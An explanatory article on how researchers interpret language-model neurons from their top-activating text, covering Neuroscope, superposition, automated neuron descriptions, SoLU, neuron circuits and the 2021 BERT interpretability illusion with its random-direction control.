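# Reading a neuron from the text that activates it most: minimal triggering text, change of corpus and the interpretability illusion

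## How a neuron is read from the text that activates it most

Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain how a trained neural network works by examining its internals. In a language model, small units called neurons do much of the computation. GPT-2 Small, a tiny model by current standards, has 36,864 of them. Training adjusts their weights until the model predicts text well, but nobody chooses what each neuron detects, so researchers have to find that out afterwards.

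Researchers usually start by running a large body of text, the corpus, through the model and reading the passages that activate the neuron most strongly. They call these passages max-activating dataset examples, or top examples. If all of them mention boats, "boats" is a reasonable first guess at what the neuron detects. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) write in *GLUScope* that studies of what makes a neuron activate are possibly the most common kind of neuron analysis. Researchers have disputed the value of guesses based on top examples since at least 2021, when Bolukbasi and colleagues found a neuron in BERT, a language model from Google, whose top examples showed one clear pattern on one corpus and a different clear pattern on another.

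### What one neuron computes

Before any text reaches the model, a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are strings from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. A common word is usually a single token that includes the space before it, such as " the" or " love". Rarer words are split into several tokens. "Antidisestablishmentarianism" becomes five, an example from Neel Nanda's *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*.

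GPT-2 Small turns each token into a vector of 768 numbers. Twelve blocks then process the vector in sequence, each adding its output to it. The running total is called the residual stream. Each token position has its own stream, and the model predicts the next token from the stream after the last block.

Each block has two parts. An attention layer moves information between positions, and in GPT-style models it can do so only from earlier tokens to later ones. A feed-forward layer (many papers write "MLP") then does computation at each position separately. A neuron is one unit in the hidden layer of the feed-forward layer; GPT-2 Small has 3,072 per block. A neuron therefore has no direct access to the previous word. If it responds to " the" only after " love", attention must already have carried some information about " love" into the stream at " the".

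Write r for the contents of the stream at one position, after a normalisation step that keeps its size steady. A neuron has a vector of input weights, w_in, and a vector of output weights, w_out, both as long as r. It computes the number

Act(w_in · r)

and adds that number times w_out to the stream. The dot product w_in · r multiplies the two lists entry by entry and sums the results, so it is large when r points in much the same direction as w_in. Act is the activation function, which lets positive inputs through and flattens negative ones. GPT-2 uses GELU(x) = xΦ(x), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. An input of 3 comes out as 2.996, and an input of −3 as −0.004. (GPT-2 also adds a constant to the dot product before applying GELU, which makes the neuron easier or harder to switch on.)

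The number Act(w_in · r) is the neuron's activation at that token. As *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) explains, the input weights determine which inputs activate a neuron, and the output weights determine its downstream effects. A search for top examples concerns only the input side, so it may show what activates a neuron but doesn't directly show how the neuron then affects the model's predictions.

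### The search

To read a neuron, a researcher first runs the model on every passage in a corpus. In a passage of n tokens, the neuron has one activation per token, a_1 to a_n. The researcher records the largest of these as the passage's score, along with the token where it occurs, called the peak token. The researcher then sorts the passages by score, keeps the top k, and reads them to look for what they share. One run over the corpus is enough for every neuron in the model, since the model computes all their activations anyway to make its predictions.

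Neuroscope, a website that Nanda built in 2022, publishes the results of such searches for a range of language models, with a page for each neuron. According to *Neuron to Graph* (2023), which takes its data from the site, the results for each neuron are the 20 training passages with the highest activations, each 1,024 tokens long. Gerstner and Schütze note that the site has not kept up with newer models, but it remains the easiest place to see what the method produces.

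Neuron 456 of a one-layer model on the site activates on " the" when the token before is " love", in what looks like the comments section of craft blogs. Perhaps it detects only the two-token sequence, and craft blogs are where people most often write that they love the colours. Or perhaps the kind of text matters too, and the same two words in a courtroom transcript would produce a much lower activation. If all twenty passages contain the sequence and look like craft-blog comments, they aren't enough to show which explanation is right. To find out, someone has to write sentences with only one of these properties and run the model on them.

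In GPT-style models, the reader can safely ignore the text after the peak token, because attention only moves information forwards and later tokens cannot have contributed to the activation there. This doesn't apply to BERT, whose attention runs in both directions. There may be a thousand tokens before the peak, any of which could have contributed, so researchers often shorten a passage to see how little of it still activates the neuron.

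Search settings vary between teams. Gerstner and Schütze ran their model on about 20 million tokens from Dolma, a general-purpose corpus for training language models. This sample contained 45,734 texts of at most 1,024 tokens, and they kept 16 per list. They allowed each text only once per list, however many high activations it contained, so one repetitive document could not take every place.

The choice of k can change the guess. For the first neuron of Pythia-12B, an open model with twelve billion parameters, the top 64 passages, each 16 tokens long, all peak on the token "Tri". They all have exactly the same activation, about 2.48, because Pythia's first feed-forward layer reads the stream before any attention has acted on it, so context can make no difference. The order of the tied passages therefore reflects nothing about the neuron. The first twenty seem to come from travel guides and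 mention boat trips from Plymouth, the Arc de Triomphe and Birmingham's Balti Triangle. A reader who stopped there might guess "tourist attractions", but passages further down the list are about jazz trios or contain program code about triangles, which doesn't fit that guess.

There is also the matter of which number to rank. Many newer models, Llama among them, use gated neurons, which have a second vector of input weights, w_gate. The activation of such a neuron is a product of two terms,

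Swish(w_gate · r) × (w_in · r),

where Swish is a smooth function much like GELU. Either term can be negative. A positive activation can therefore arise in two quite different ways, from two positive terms or from two negative ones, and a list of the highest activations may contain only one sort.

Gerstner and Schütze describe a neuron in the final layer of OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data is public. The neuron's output weights correspond closely to the token "again", yet the passages with the highest activations, where both terms are positive, show no obvious pattern. The strongest activation peaks on "door", where the next word is "often", and the second strongest peaks on the last syllable of "volcanoes". Both terms are negative at 17.34% of tokens, and the largest activations of this kind occur where "again" is the next word or at least a plausible one, for instance on "once".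 These activations are too small to reach the overall list because Swish never falls far below zero. An ordinary Neuroscope-style search would have missed them, and a reader would have judged the neuron uninterpretable.

The last step is to describe what the activating texts have in common. Because even a small model has tens of thousands of neurons, researchers increasingly give this step to another language model. One procedure on Neuronpedia, a public platform for exploring the insides of language models, gives the explaining model the peak tokens and 24 tokens of text around each peak, and asks for a concise description. Different explaining models can produce different descriptions. For the first neuron of GPT-2 Small, GPT-4 Turbo's explanation on Neuronpedia is that the neuron responds to words for personal names or locations, while GPT-5's mentions a specific NBA player, runs of repeated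 numerals and patterns resembling ASCII art. Both came from the same prompting method, and neither has been scored on how well it predicts the neuron's activations, so it would be rash to trust either without a test.

### Features, and how neurons may hold them

The phrase "what a neuron detects" assumes that the neuron detects one thing. To say when this is true, researchers use the term "feature" for a property of the input that the model represents internally. For example, being the last token in the phrase "Eiffel Tower" is a feature if the model keeps track of it, and so is being Python code. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary* acknowledges that the idea is fuzzy and best understood from examples. Under a common hypothesis that makes it more precise, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, whose axes are the activations of the neurons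 in a layer.

A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to a single feature, such as the phrase "for example", and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features, such as pictures of dice and pictures of poets. In practice the distinction is loose. Nanda would still call a neuron monosemantic if it responded very strongly to one feature and slightly to a number of others. This matters for the method because a list of the highest activations leaves out the slight responses.

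The leading explanation for why a model would use one neuron for both dice and poets is superposition, where the model stores more features than it has neurons. For example, a layer might have two neurons and three features to store. Feature A raises only the first neuron, so its direction is (1, 0). Feature B raises only the second, so its direction is (0, 1). Feature C has no neuron left and raises both a little, so its direction is (0.7, 0.7). The first neuron then responds to both A and C, even if the two are unrelated.

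The drawback of this arrangement is that when A and B occur together, the layer's activations are (1, 1), which later layers can easily process as a strong case of C. Such collisions are rare when the features are rare. Two independent features that each appear in 1% of inputs occur together in only 0.01% of them. The arrangement is therefore often worthwhile for a model that represents a great many rare features.

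Superposition produces polysemantic neurons, but neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Suppose two neurons store just two features, with directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Each neuron responds to both features, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there are no more features than neurons, so solving two equations in two unknowns recovers how much of each feature is present. This requires reading both neurons together.

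### From images to text

The practice of asking what a single neuron responds to comes from neuroscience. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a course page, describes a neuron in the human hippocampus that fired for pictures of Halle Berry as Catwoman, for drawings of her and for her written name, but not for other famous actors. Goh and colleagues later claimed to have found the same phenomenon in CLIP, an OpenAI model that relates images to text. Their best-known example is a neuron that responds to Spider-Man.

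Researchers studying vision models had two ways to find out what a neuron responded to. They could collect dataset images that made the neuron fire, or they could generate an image through feature visualization. This method starts from some image, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect the neuron's activation, changes the pixels accordingly, and repeats. OpenAI published Microscope, a collection of such visualizations covering every significant layer and neuron of eight vision models. Neuroscope is its nearest counterpart for text.

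Feature visualization did not transfer easily to language because it adjusts the input in small steps, and text can't be adjusted that way. A pixel can become slightly brighter, but no token is a tenth of the way from " dog" to " cat". Some researchers fed their models artificial word sequences instead. These were often ungrammatical, so a neuron might respond to some oddity of the input, such as repetition, rather than to a concept. Passages from a real corpus avoid that problem, which is a large part of their appeal.

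*Fluent dreaming for language models* (2024) describes a workable substitute for feature visualization. Its algorithm uses gradients to shortlist replacement tokens for each position in a prompt, and so builds up text that strongly activates a chosen neuron. Sixty runs on one neuron in Pythia-12B produced phrases related to examples, along with the Spanish "ejemplo", the misspelling "exmaple", and strings like "for EX'd example", which hardly anyone would write. A corpus search could have revealed much of this neuron's behaviour but would almost certainly have missed strings like that last one.

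Work on images had also shown early on that the choice of data matters. Google Research's *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* describes how one neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier, might respond to a dog's ear and others to other kinds of image patch. An activation atlas maps the combinations in which such neurons commonly fire. The full article, published in the journal Distill under the same title, lists as one limitation that an atlas depends on the data used to sample the activations, in this case a million random images from the ImageNet training set. A search for top examples depends on its data even more, since it keeps only a handful of passages from the whole corpus.

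Bolukbasi and colleagues call this problem in language models the interpretability illusion, meaning that a consistent pattern in a neuron's top examples on one corpus does not hold on another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, use the same term for a different problem, which does not involve a corpus or top examples. It concerns subspace activation patching, a technique for changing what a model does in mid-computation. The researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and again on "The Colosseum is in", and during the second run overwrites the activations along one chosen direction with their values from the first. Makelov and colleagues show that the model's answer can change to "Paris" even if the model does not store the location along that direction. The direction may combine one component that differs between the two prompts but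 has no influence on the output with another that could influence the output but is normally inactive. Patching then activates the second component and changes the answer by a route that the model does not ordinarily use. Makelov and colleagues treat the BERT result of Bolukbasi and colleagues as a separate matter, which they attribute to subtle polysemanticity.

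## The case for trusting top-activating text

Neel Nanda, who built Neuroscope, considers reading a neuron's top examples a useful but somewhat unreliable technique. He thinks a consistent pattern in those examples is fairly good evidence that the model represents the corresponding feature and that the neuron responds strongly to it. He also warns that the pattern doesn't show that the neuron represents only that feature.

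### Three conclusions a reader might draw

Suppose that all twenty top examples of a neuron mention boats. A reader might conclude that

- the model represents boats, and this neuron responds strongly to them;
- the neuron responds only to boats;
- boats are what the neuron contributes to the output, so that its activation makes text about boats more likely.

Each of these claims is stronger than the one before. The strong response is the easiest to establish. If one passage in a thousand mentions boats, the probability that twenty passages drawn at random would all do so is 10^−60. The reader chose the pattern after seeing the passages, which makes a coincidence more likely, but even with a million candidate patterns the probability would be only about 10^−54. The more serious risk is that the reader has misnamed the pattern. Nanda mentions a neuron that seems to respond to cutlery when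 it really responds to forks. Another might seem to respond to romance novels when it responds to fiction in general, because the corpus contains little other fiction.

The claim that a neuron responds only to boats covers every token where the neuron is noticeably active. A list like Gerstner and Schütze's contains about one text in 2,900, so its reader never sees most of those tokens.

Top examples are evidence only about a neuron's input, so they leave open how it affects the model's output. *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI's announcement of a 2023 project, gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely in the next word or help the model keep a count of sentences, and its top examples would look the same in either case.

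The claim Nanda defends about strong responses is enough for a researcher who only wants to know which features a model contains, since it then matters little whether the neurons are monosemantic. Monosemanticity matters a great deal when studying how the neurons themselves fit into the model's computation. In both cases, Nanda recommends trying to disprove a guess about what a neuron responds to with new text, including text that should not activate it.

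### Why start with the strongest activations

Most neurons are inactive, or nearly so, on most text, so a reader would need to look at a great many random passages to find out what a neuron responds to.

The search also requires no list of concepts made in advance. A common alternative is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict from the model's activations whether a concept is present. To train one, a researcher must first think of the concept and then label texts that do and don't contain it. Top examples can reveal features that nobody would have thought to list. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic paper that Nanda co-wrote, describes a neuron that appears to activate on numbers only when they count people. It also describes three neurons that activate on the word "die", one in German text, one in Dutch and one in Afrikaans.

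The last reason is that a neuron has its largest effect where it activates most strongly. An activation of 10 changes the residual stream ten times as much as an activation of 1, so someone with time for only twenty passages does well to start with the strongest activations. But reading only those passages can miss most of the neuron's total effect, because weak activations can be far more common. If a neuron reaches 10 once and 0.5 a thousand times in 100,000 tokens, the weak activations add up to 500 and the strong one to 10.

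### Counting interpretable neurons

Elhage and colleagues used top examples to compare whole models. They wanted to know whether a change of architecture could make neurons easier to interpret, and replaced GELU with an activation function of their own, the softmax linear unit or SoLU:

SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer. Softmax turns the list into positive shares that add up to one, with much larger shares for the larger inputs, and SoLU multiplies each input by its share. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). Inputs of (1, 1, 1, 1) shrink to a quarter each, while (4, 0, 0, 0) passes through almost unchanged. SoLU therefore preserves a feature that activates one neuron strongly but removes most of the strength of a feature spread thinly over many, so training should tend to give each feature its own neuron.

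To see whether this worked, the team trained models with and without SoLU at five sizes, from 1 layer to 64, and picked 60 neurons at random from each. For every neuron, one of the authors looked at about 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, with the activations shaded in red. Without knowing which model the neuron came from, they had one to two minutes to decide whether a single rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80% of the strongest activations.

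In models of up to 40 layers, evaluators judged about 35% of the ordinary neurons and about 60% of the SoLU neurons interpretable. At 64 layers, the figures were 33% and 42%. One evaluator passed only about 20% of the ordinary neurons, while the other two passed about 40%. The stricter evaluator seems to have been less willing to overlook small activations.

The evaluators worked blind, so SoLU probably did make a real difference to the strongest activations. Nanda objects that the result is much better evidence that the neurons respond strongly to a feature than that they respond only to it. Elhage and colleagues had also pointed out that the evaluators rarely saw text that fitted the pattern but left the neuron inactive, so a neuron they took to detect music might have responded to only some kinds of music.

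In a note added after publication, the team wrote that they had become more pessimistic about this measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one clear pattern among its strong activations would usually show the same pattern among its weak ones, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least for models designed to have clean strong activations. Weak activations may also matter more in SoLU models than their size suggests, because these models need an extra normalisation step after SoLU to match the performance of ordinary ones, and that step can scale weak activations back up.

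Elhage and colleagues also had evidence about the output of a few neurons. In a one-layer model, no later layer processes what a neuron adds to the stream, so its output weights directly show which next tokens it makes more likely. The top examples for one such neuron are base64, an encoding that turns data into strings of letters and digits and often appears in web addresses. The neuron raises the probability of fragments in mixed upper and lower case and lowers that of common English words. Since the input and output evidence agree, it is reasonable to say that the neuron contributes base64.

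The token that activates a neuron doesn't always show what the neuron does. A neuron in one of the larger models activates on the token "n" and raises the probability of "app", which helps the model write "nappies". A reader who looked only at the peak token would describe the neuron as detecting the letter n. The text after the peak cannot have caused the activation, but in a case like this it is a good clue to the neuron's effect.

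### Explanations written by a language model

At a minute and a half per neuron, reading all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2, would take about 7,700 hours. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 for this job, as they describe in the full paper behind OpenAI's announcement. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the method's three steps in their class notes, *Automated Interpretability*.

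1. The researchers run GPT-2 XL on tens of thousands of short texts and give GPT-4 the top examples of one neuron, with the activation at every token rescaled to run from 0 to 10. GPT-4 writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to.
2. Another instance of GPT-4, the simulator, receives the explanation and some new text, without the activations. It predicts the activation at each token. The prediction is the sum of k × P(k) for k from 0 to 10, where P(k) is the probability that the simulator gives to the answer k.
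3. The researchers calculate the correlation between the predicted and the true activations. A score of 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly in proportion, and a score of 0 means that they have no linear relation.

Suppose a neuron's true activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 8 and 2, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 5 and 5. The correlation is about 0.76, even though the simulator predicts the same activation for the last two tokens. A fairly rough explanation can therefore score about 0.8.

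Accounts differ on the settings Bills and colleagues used. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, report 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens, of which GPT-4 received the top five. Atkinson and Feucht report 50,000 texts, of which it received the top twenty. In both accounts GPT-4 was given top-activating examples, which Bills and colleagues had found to produce better explanations than random text.

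What an explanation's score means depends on the text used for scoring. Random text contains few activations, so scores based on it alone are hard to rely on, and a polysemantic neuron may have no short explanation that fits everything it does. Bills and colleagues therefore also reported scores on a mixture of top examples and random passages. A high score on this mixture is mainly evidence that the neuron responds strongly to the feature in the explanation. The random passages lower the scores of explanations that are far too broad, but they provide little evidence about what else activates the neuron.

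The team also devised a score based on the model's output. They replaced the neuron's true activations with the simulated ones while GPT-2 XL was running and measured how much its next-token probabilities changed. The score is 1 minus the ratio of this change to the change caused by using the neuron's average activation instead. A perfect simulation scores 1, and one that is no better than the average scores 0. Because this requires much more computation, the team mostly used correlation, which they had found to be a reasonable substitute. Even a high score only means that the explanation predicts the neuron's activation well enough to preserve its effect on the output, and a researcher would still have to find out what that effect is.

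In 2023, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations that scored at least 0.8, and acknowledged that the vast majority of explanations scored badly. GPT-4 also did worse than people. *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an average score of 0.151.

The prompt may have been part of the problem, because it interrupted the text with a number after every token. Lee and colleagues instead showed the plain text followed by a list of the most strongly activating tokens. With GPT-3.5 as the explaining model, the average score on randomly chosen neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4, all five prompts they compared scored between 0.119 and 0.125, so the prompt is very unlikely to have been the main problem. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) audited the GPT-4 explanations and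 reported discouraging results even for the top 0.6% of neurons.

### Descriptions of every neuron in Llama

Choi and colleagues, at the research organisation Transluce, improved on this procedure and applied it to all 458,752 neurons of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Their corpus combined about a million chat conversations with ten billion tokens of web text, because the model had learned from web text and its users would mostly chat with it. Llama's neurons are gated and can have strongly negative activations, so they collected the most positive and the most negative examples separately. One neuron's positive examples mention the eastern Sierra and breweries on the east coast, and its negative examples mention Portland and Puget Sound, in the Pacific Northwest.

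Even separate lists would not have helped with the "again" neuron in OLMo-7B, whose informative activations are positive but small.

For each list, a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned for the task proposed 25 descriptions. A small simulator, also fine-tuned, scored each description on 20 held-out top examples and 5 random passages, and the team kept the one with the highest score. Having many proposals helps because the first is often bad. For example, the top examples of one neuron in the last layer include a notice to shareholders in capital letters, a Russian chat reply and an Italian sentence about black holes. In an illustration with five proposals, a description along the lines of technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored highest, at 0.86.

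On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average. Descriptions by a human expert, who could use the simulator to revise them, averaged 0.55. The fine-tuned simulator might have given higher scores to descriptions that resembled its training data, so the team repeated the comparison with an ordinary prompted model. The automatic descriptions still scored higher, at 0.38 against 0.34. The whole procedure cost less than five cents per neuron. Machines can evidently describe neurons about as well as a careful person who spends a few minutes on each, and far more cheaply.

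Choi and colleagues don't regard their descriptions as representative of a neuron's full behaviour, because they scored them mostly on top examples. When they used the descriptions, they sometimes found that a model's behaviour depended on neurons at activation levels well below those of the top examples, where the descriptions might not apply. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible. These observations weaken the argument that strong activations are the ones that matter for output.

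Neuronpedia has tried to make descriptions reflect what a unit outputs as well as what activates it. Its *np_max-act-logits* prompt, a variant of its usual one that imitates a procedure Anthropic used, gives the explaining model the ten tokens that the unit promotes most, along with the peak tokens and surrounding text. Explaining models can still disagree. For one unit in Gemma 2, an open model from Google, Gemini 2.0 Flash proposed "con" and GPT-4.1 nano proposed "science/tech". This unit, like most of those that people have recently described with the prompt, isn't a neuron. It comes from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to represent a model's activations with a few active units out of a large set, in the hope that each responds to one feature.

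### Recent work that returns to neurons

Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because researchers thought neurons were too polysemantic to explain a model's behaviour. Some researchers have since gone back to neurons. One approach is to change the model, as SoLU does. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* describes models trained with most weights forced to zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. The parts of these models that perform simple tasks often contain neurons that correspond to natural concepts, though the sparser models are less capable. A reply, *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, presents evidence that the method used to isolate those parts can give a misleading picture of how the model does the task.

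Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, leave the model as it is. They looked for circuits, meaning small sets of units that account for the model's behaviour on a task. In one task, Llama 3.1 8B has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The researchers score each neuron by multiplying its activation by an estimate of how much a small change in it would alter the model's preference between the two verbs. They keep the neurons with the highest scores and set all the others to their average activations. The faithfulness of the result is

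(m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_full − m_empty),

where m is the preference for the correct verb, measured with only the circuit intact, with nothing intact and with the full model. A circuit with a faithfulness of 1 does as well as the whole model.

About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on four tasks of this kind, about as many units as sparse autoencoders need. Earlier comparisons made neurons look much worse, partly because researchers used the output of the feed-forward layer, which sums the neurons' contributions, instead of the neurons' activations. That choice alone made circuits about a hundred times larger.

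This result doesn't establish that the descriptions are right, because a small circuit could still consist of polysemantic neurons. The study's second part addresses that question more directly. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, the chat version of the model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. Arora and colleagues found 257 neurons with a substantial influence on the answer and looked them up in Transluce's database. They picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

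They then multiplied the activations in each group by a chosen factor between −4 and 4. Doing this to five of the six groups changed the model's top answer. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for instance, the model named the capital of a different state. Changing the activation of a single neuron in the "say a capital" group made the model answer with the state instead of the capital in most of a set of 50 such questions. That neuron's description, based on its top examples, is the word "is" in statements about state capitals.

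This is among the better evidence that top examples can point to what a neuron contributes. The description was written without knowledge of these questions, and the intervention had an effect that fits it. But the researchers selected 23 neurons out of 257 partly for their descriptions, and some fit only loosely. One neuron in the "say Austin" group, for example, is described as "words ending in 'un'". The experiment also gives little evidence of what the same neurons do in text unrelated to capitals.

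*ADAG* (2026), by the same four researchers, goes further and describes groups of neurons automatically. It produces separate descriptions of the input that drives a group and of the group's contribution to the output, and Claude Opus 4.6 combines them into a summary. Top examples appear as additional material.

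## The case against: the BERT experiment of 2021

On questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 in BERT's last layer appears to respond to song titles. On Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activate it most describe events and give their dates. On novels, they describe characters taking out objects. Each set of sentences is consistent enough that someone who had only that corpus would probably accept the obvious description, and someone who saw only the song titles would have no reason to expect the other two patterns.

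The example comes from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi and colleagues described the illusion. BERT's training data included Wikipedia and novels, so unfamiliar text doesn't explain why those two lists differ.

Neuron 221 alone refutes only the claim that a neuron responds only to what its top examples share. The neuron could still respond strongly to song titles, which is the more modest kind of claim Nanda defends. The rest of the study challenges that modest claim more seriously, because it compares neurons with directions that nobody expects to mean anything.

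### Ten sentences and two annotators

Bolukbasi and colleagues used the base version of BERT, which has twelve layers and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers. The model was "uncased", meaning it converts all text to lower case, so the neuron cannot be responding to the capital letters in a song title.

BERT's tokenizer places a special marker at the start of every input. Because BERT's attention runs in both directions, the marker's vector can contain information from the whole sentence by the last layer, and researchers often use it as a summary. The team computed this vector for 624,712 sentences from four corpora and called each of its 768 coordinates a neuron. Each neuron therefore has one activation per sentence, rather than one per token as in a GPT-style model, so the reader can't use a peak token to identify which word mattered.

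The team took the ten sentences with the highest activations for a given neuron and corpus. Two annotators read each set and decided whether the sentences shared a pattern. They also read sets of random sentences, without knowing which sets were random. The random sets measure how readily people find a pattern in unrelated sentences.

The team built further sets from random directions. A sentence's activation along a direction is the dot product of its vector with that direction. A neuron is the special case in which the direction has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. In three dimensions, for example, a sentence with the vector (2, −1, 3) has an activation of 3 on the third neuron and 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6 along the direction (0.6, 0, 0.8). A random direction in BERT mixes all 768 coordinates arbitrarily, and there is no reason to think the model uses it for anything in particular.

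| How the team chose the sentences | Sets | Sets with a pattern | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activations of a neuron | 25 | 80% | 61–91% |
| Highest activations along a random direction | 33 | 82% | 66–91% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 5–31% |

The study reports no confidence intervals, as Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. The intervals in the table come from applying the standard Wilson formula to the study's percentages and sample sizes. They are wide, but the gap between 80% and 14% is much too large to be due to chance, so the annotators weren't simply seeing patterns in everything.

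The team also counted how many different patterns each neuron had across the four corpora. A count of 1 means the same pattern on every corpus, and 4 means a different pattern on each. The average was 2.5, so neuron 221, with three, is not much of an outlier.

### Random directions have patterns too

A random direction in 768 dimensions is almost perpendicular to every neuron's axis. If its length is 1, its largest entry is typically about 0.12, so it is more than 80 degrees from the nearest axis. The random directions therefore can't have done so well by happening to resemble neurons.

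Suppose a researcher has a direction in BERT's last layer, doesn't know whether it is a neuron or a random direction, and finds a clear pattern in its top ten sentences. Such patterns appear in 80% of the neuron sets and 82% of the random-direction sets, a ratio of 0.98, so finding one should barely change the researcher's opinion. Shi and colleagues likewise conclude that, in this setting, a convincing description doesn't distinguish one of the model's coordinates from a random direction. The pattern is informative if the alternative is that the sentences were chosen at random, where the ratio is 0.80/0.14, or about 5.7, but a researcher who searched for the top sentences already knows they weren't.

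The calculation about boats has the same weakness, because it only rules out the possibility that the passages were picked at random. An arbitrary direction might have produced an equally uniform list.

Neuron 221 does respond strongly to song titles, at least among Quora questions. But similar claims are true of most random directions, so we learn very little from this one about what the neuron is for, and much less than the list of its top sentences seemed to offer. The patterns do suggest that BERT gives similar vectors to similar sentences, which is of some use to someone who only wants to know what information the model represents. Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the geometry of these vectors and partly to the narrowness of common corpora.

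A similar result had turned up in image networks eight years earlier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, are better known for showing that tiny changes to an image can make a network misclassify it. In the same paper they compared single units with random directions. If φ(x) is the vector of a layer's activations on an image x, the usual method looks for the images with the largest

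φ(x) · e_i,

where e_i has a 1 in position i and 0 elsewhere. They replaced e_i with a random vector v and ran the search again. They did this for a network that reads handwritten digits and for AlexNet, a network that classifies photographs, using images held back from training.

On the digits, one unit seemed sensitive to a round stroke at the bottom and another to a diagonal straight stroke. The random directions gave rows of digits that looked equally uniform, and one direction seemed sensitive to a loop at the lower left. The results on photographs were similar. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that the semantic information lies in the space of activations as a whole, and that the units are no better than random axes for inspecting it.

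Their paper offers less evidence than the BERT study. It prints a few rows of images for units and for random directions and leaves readers to compare them by eye, with no blind annotators, counts or rows of random images. They did anticipate the problem with changing the corpus, however. They noted that such analysis may help explain a network's behaviour on a particular subset of inputs but doesn't explain what it does on the rest.

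Other work on image networks suggests the opposite. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) cites an earlier finding that single units match meaningful concepts more closely than random directions do. Both results could be right. Ten images or sentences can easily have something in common, so a unit and a random direction may both pass that test even if the unit matches one concept much more closely over the rest of the data. The annotators in the BERT study could not measure that difference, because they saw only the ten sentences with the highest activations.

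### What the study calls a neuron

The most serious objection is that the units Bolukbasi and colleagues studied aren't neurons in the usual, feed-forward sense. They are coordinates of BERT's version of the residual stream, and Nanda writes that the residual stream has no neurons.

The difference matters because of the activation function. In a feed-forward layer, GELU acts on each neuron separately. If two neurons have inputs (1, −1), GELU turns them into (0.84, −0.16). If we instead rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the inputs become (1.41, 0), and applying GELU and rotating back gives (0.92, −0.92). The result depends on the axes, so the neurons' own axes are special, and there is some reason to expect training to align features with them. Nanda calls such axes a privileged basis and adds that they don't have to be interpretable.

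The residual stream has no such step. Layers read from it and write to it by multiplying and adding, so if someone rotated the whole stream and adjusted the weights to match, the model would compute almost exactly the same thing. The stream's coordinates are still slightly special, because computers store them as separate numbers, the usual training algorithm treats them separately, and normalisation rescales each one. Szegedy and colleagues similarly argued that the individual coordinates of word vectors are unlikely to mean anything, because rotating the space leaves the representation intact. There was therefore little reason to expect coordinate 221 to be more meaningful than a random direction.

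There is some evidence that the choice of axes matters in practice. Arora and colleagues got their large circuits from feed-forward outputs, which have the same coordinates as the residual stream. SoLU changes only how the neurons activate, and its success would be strange if the neurons' axes were as arbitrary as the stream's.

So it would be a mistake to apply the 80% and 82% figures to feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 or Llama. Finding out whether those neurons do better than random directions requires running the control on them.

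The result about changing the corpus is more likely to hold for feed-forward neurons, because it requires only that a neuron respond to several features, and many of them do. The average might well be lower than 2.5, though, because a feed-forward neuron that lines up with a single feature should show the same pattern on every corpus that contains the feature often enough.

Even for BERT, the evidence comes almost entirely from the last layer. The team looked at layers 2 and 7, but only informally.

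### How many neurons did they compare?

It is also hard to tell from the study how many neurons the annotators compared across corpora. Of the 25 neuron sets, five come from one corpus, eight from another and six from each of the other two. These numbers would be equal if every neuron had contributed a set from every corpus. At most five neurons can have had sets from all four. Unless the same neuron appears twice for one corpus, there must have been at least eight neurons in total.

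The published average of 2.5 patterns per neuron may come from the 25 sets, but this is a guess. Annotators found a pattern in 80% of them, which is 20 sets. If these 20 sets came from eight neurons and had one pattern each, and if no pattern appeared on a second corpus, the average would be 20/8 = 2.5. However, Shi and colleagues write of 25 coordinates. If each set came from a different coordinate, no neuron in these counts had sets from two corpora, and the average would have to come from other annotations. The paper leaves this unclear. Another of its tables doesn't resolve the question, because the annotations in it add up to 204, although 87 sets with two annotators each should give 174.

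The number of neurons studied matters because neuron 221 is only one example. Showing that BERT's neurons typically change their pattern between corpora requires a decent sample of neurons, each read on several corpora. If the reconstruction above is right, the sample was eight neurons out of 768.

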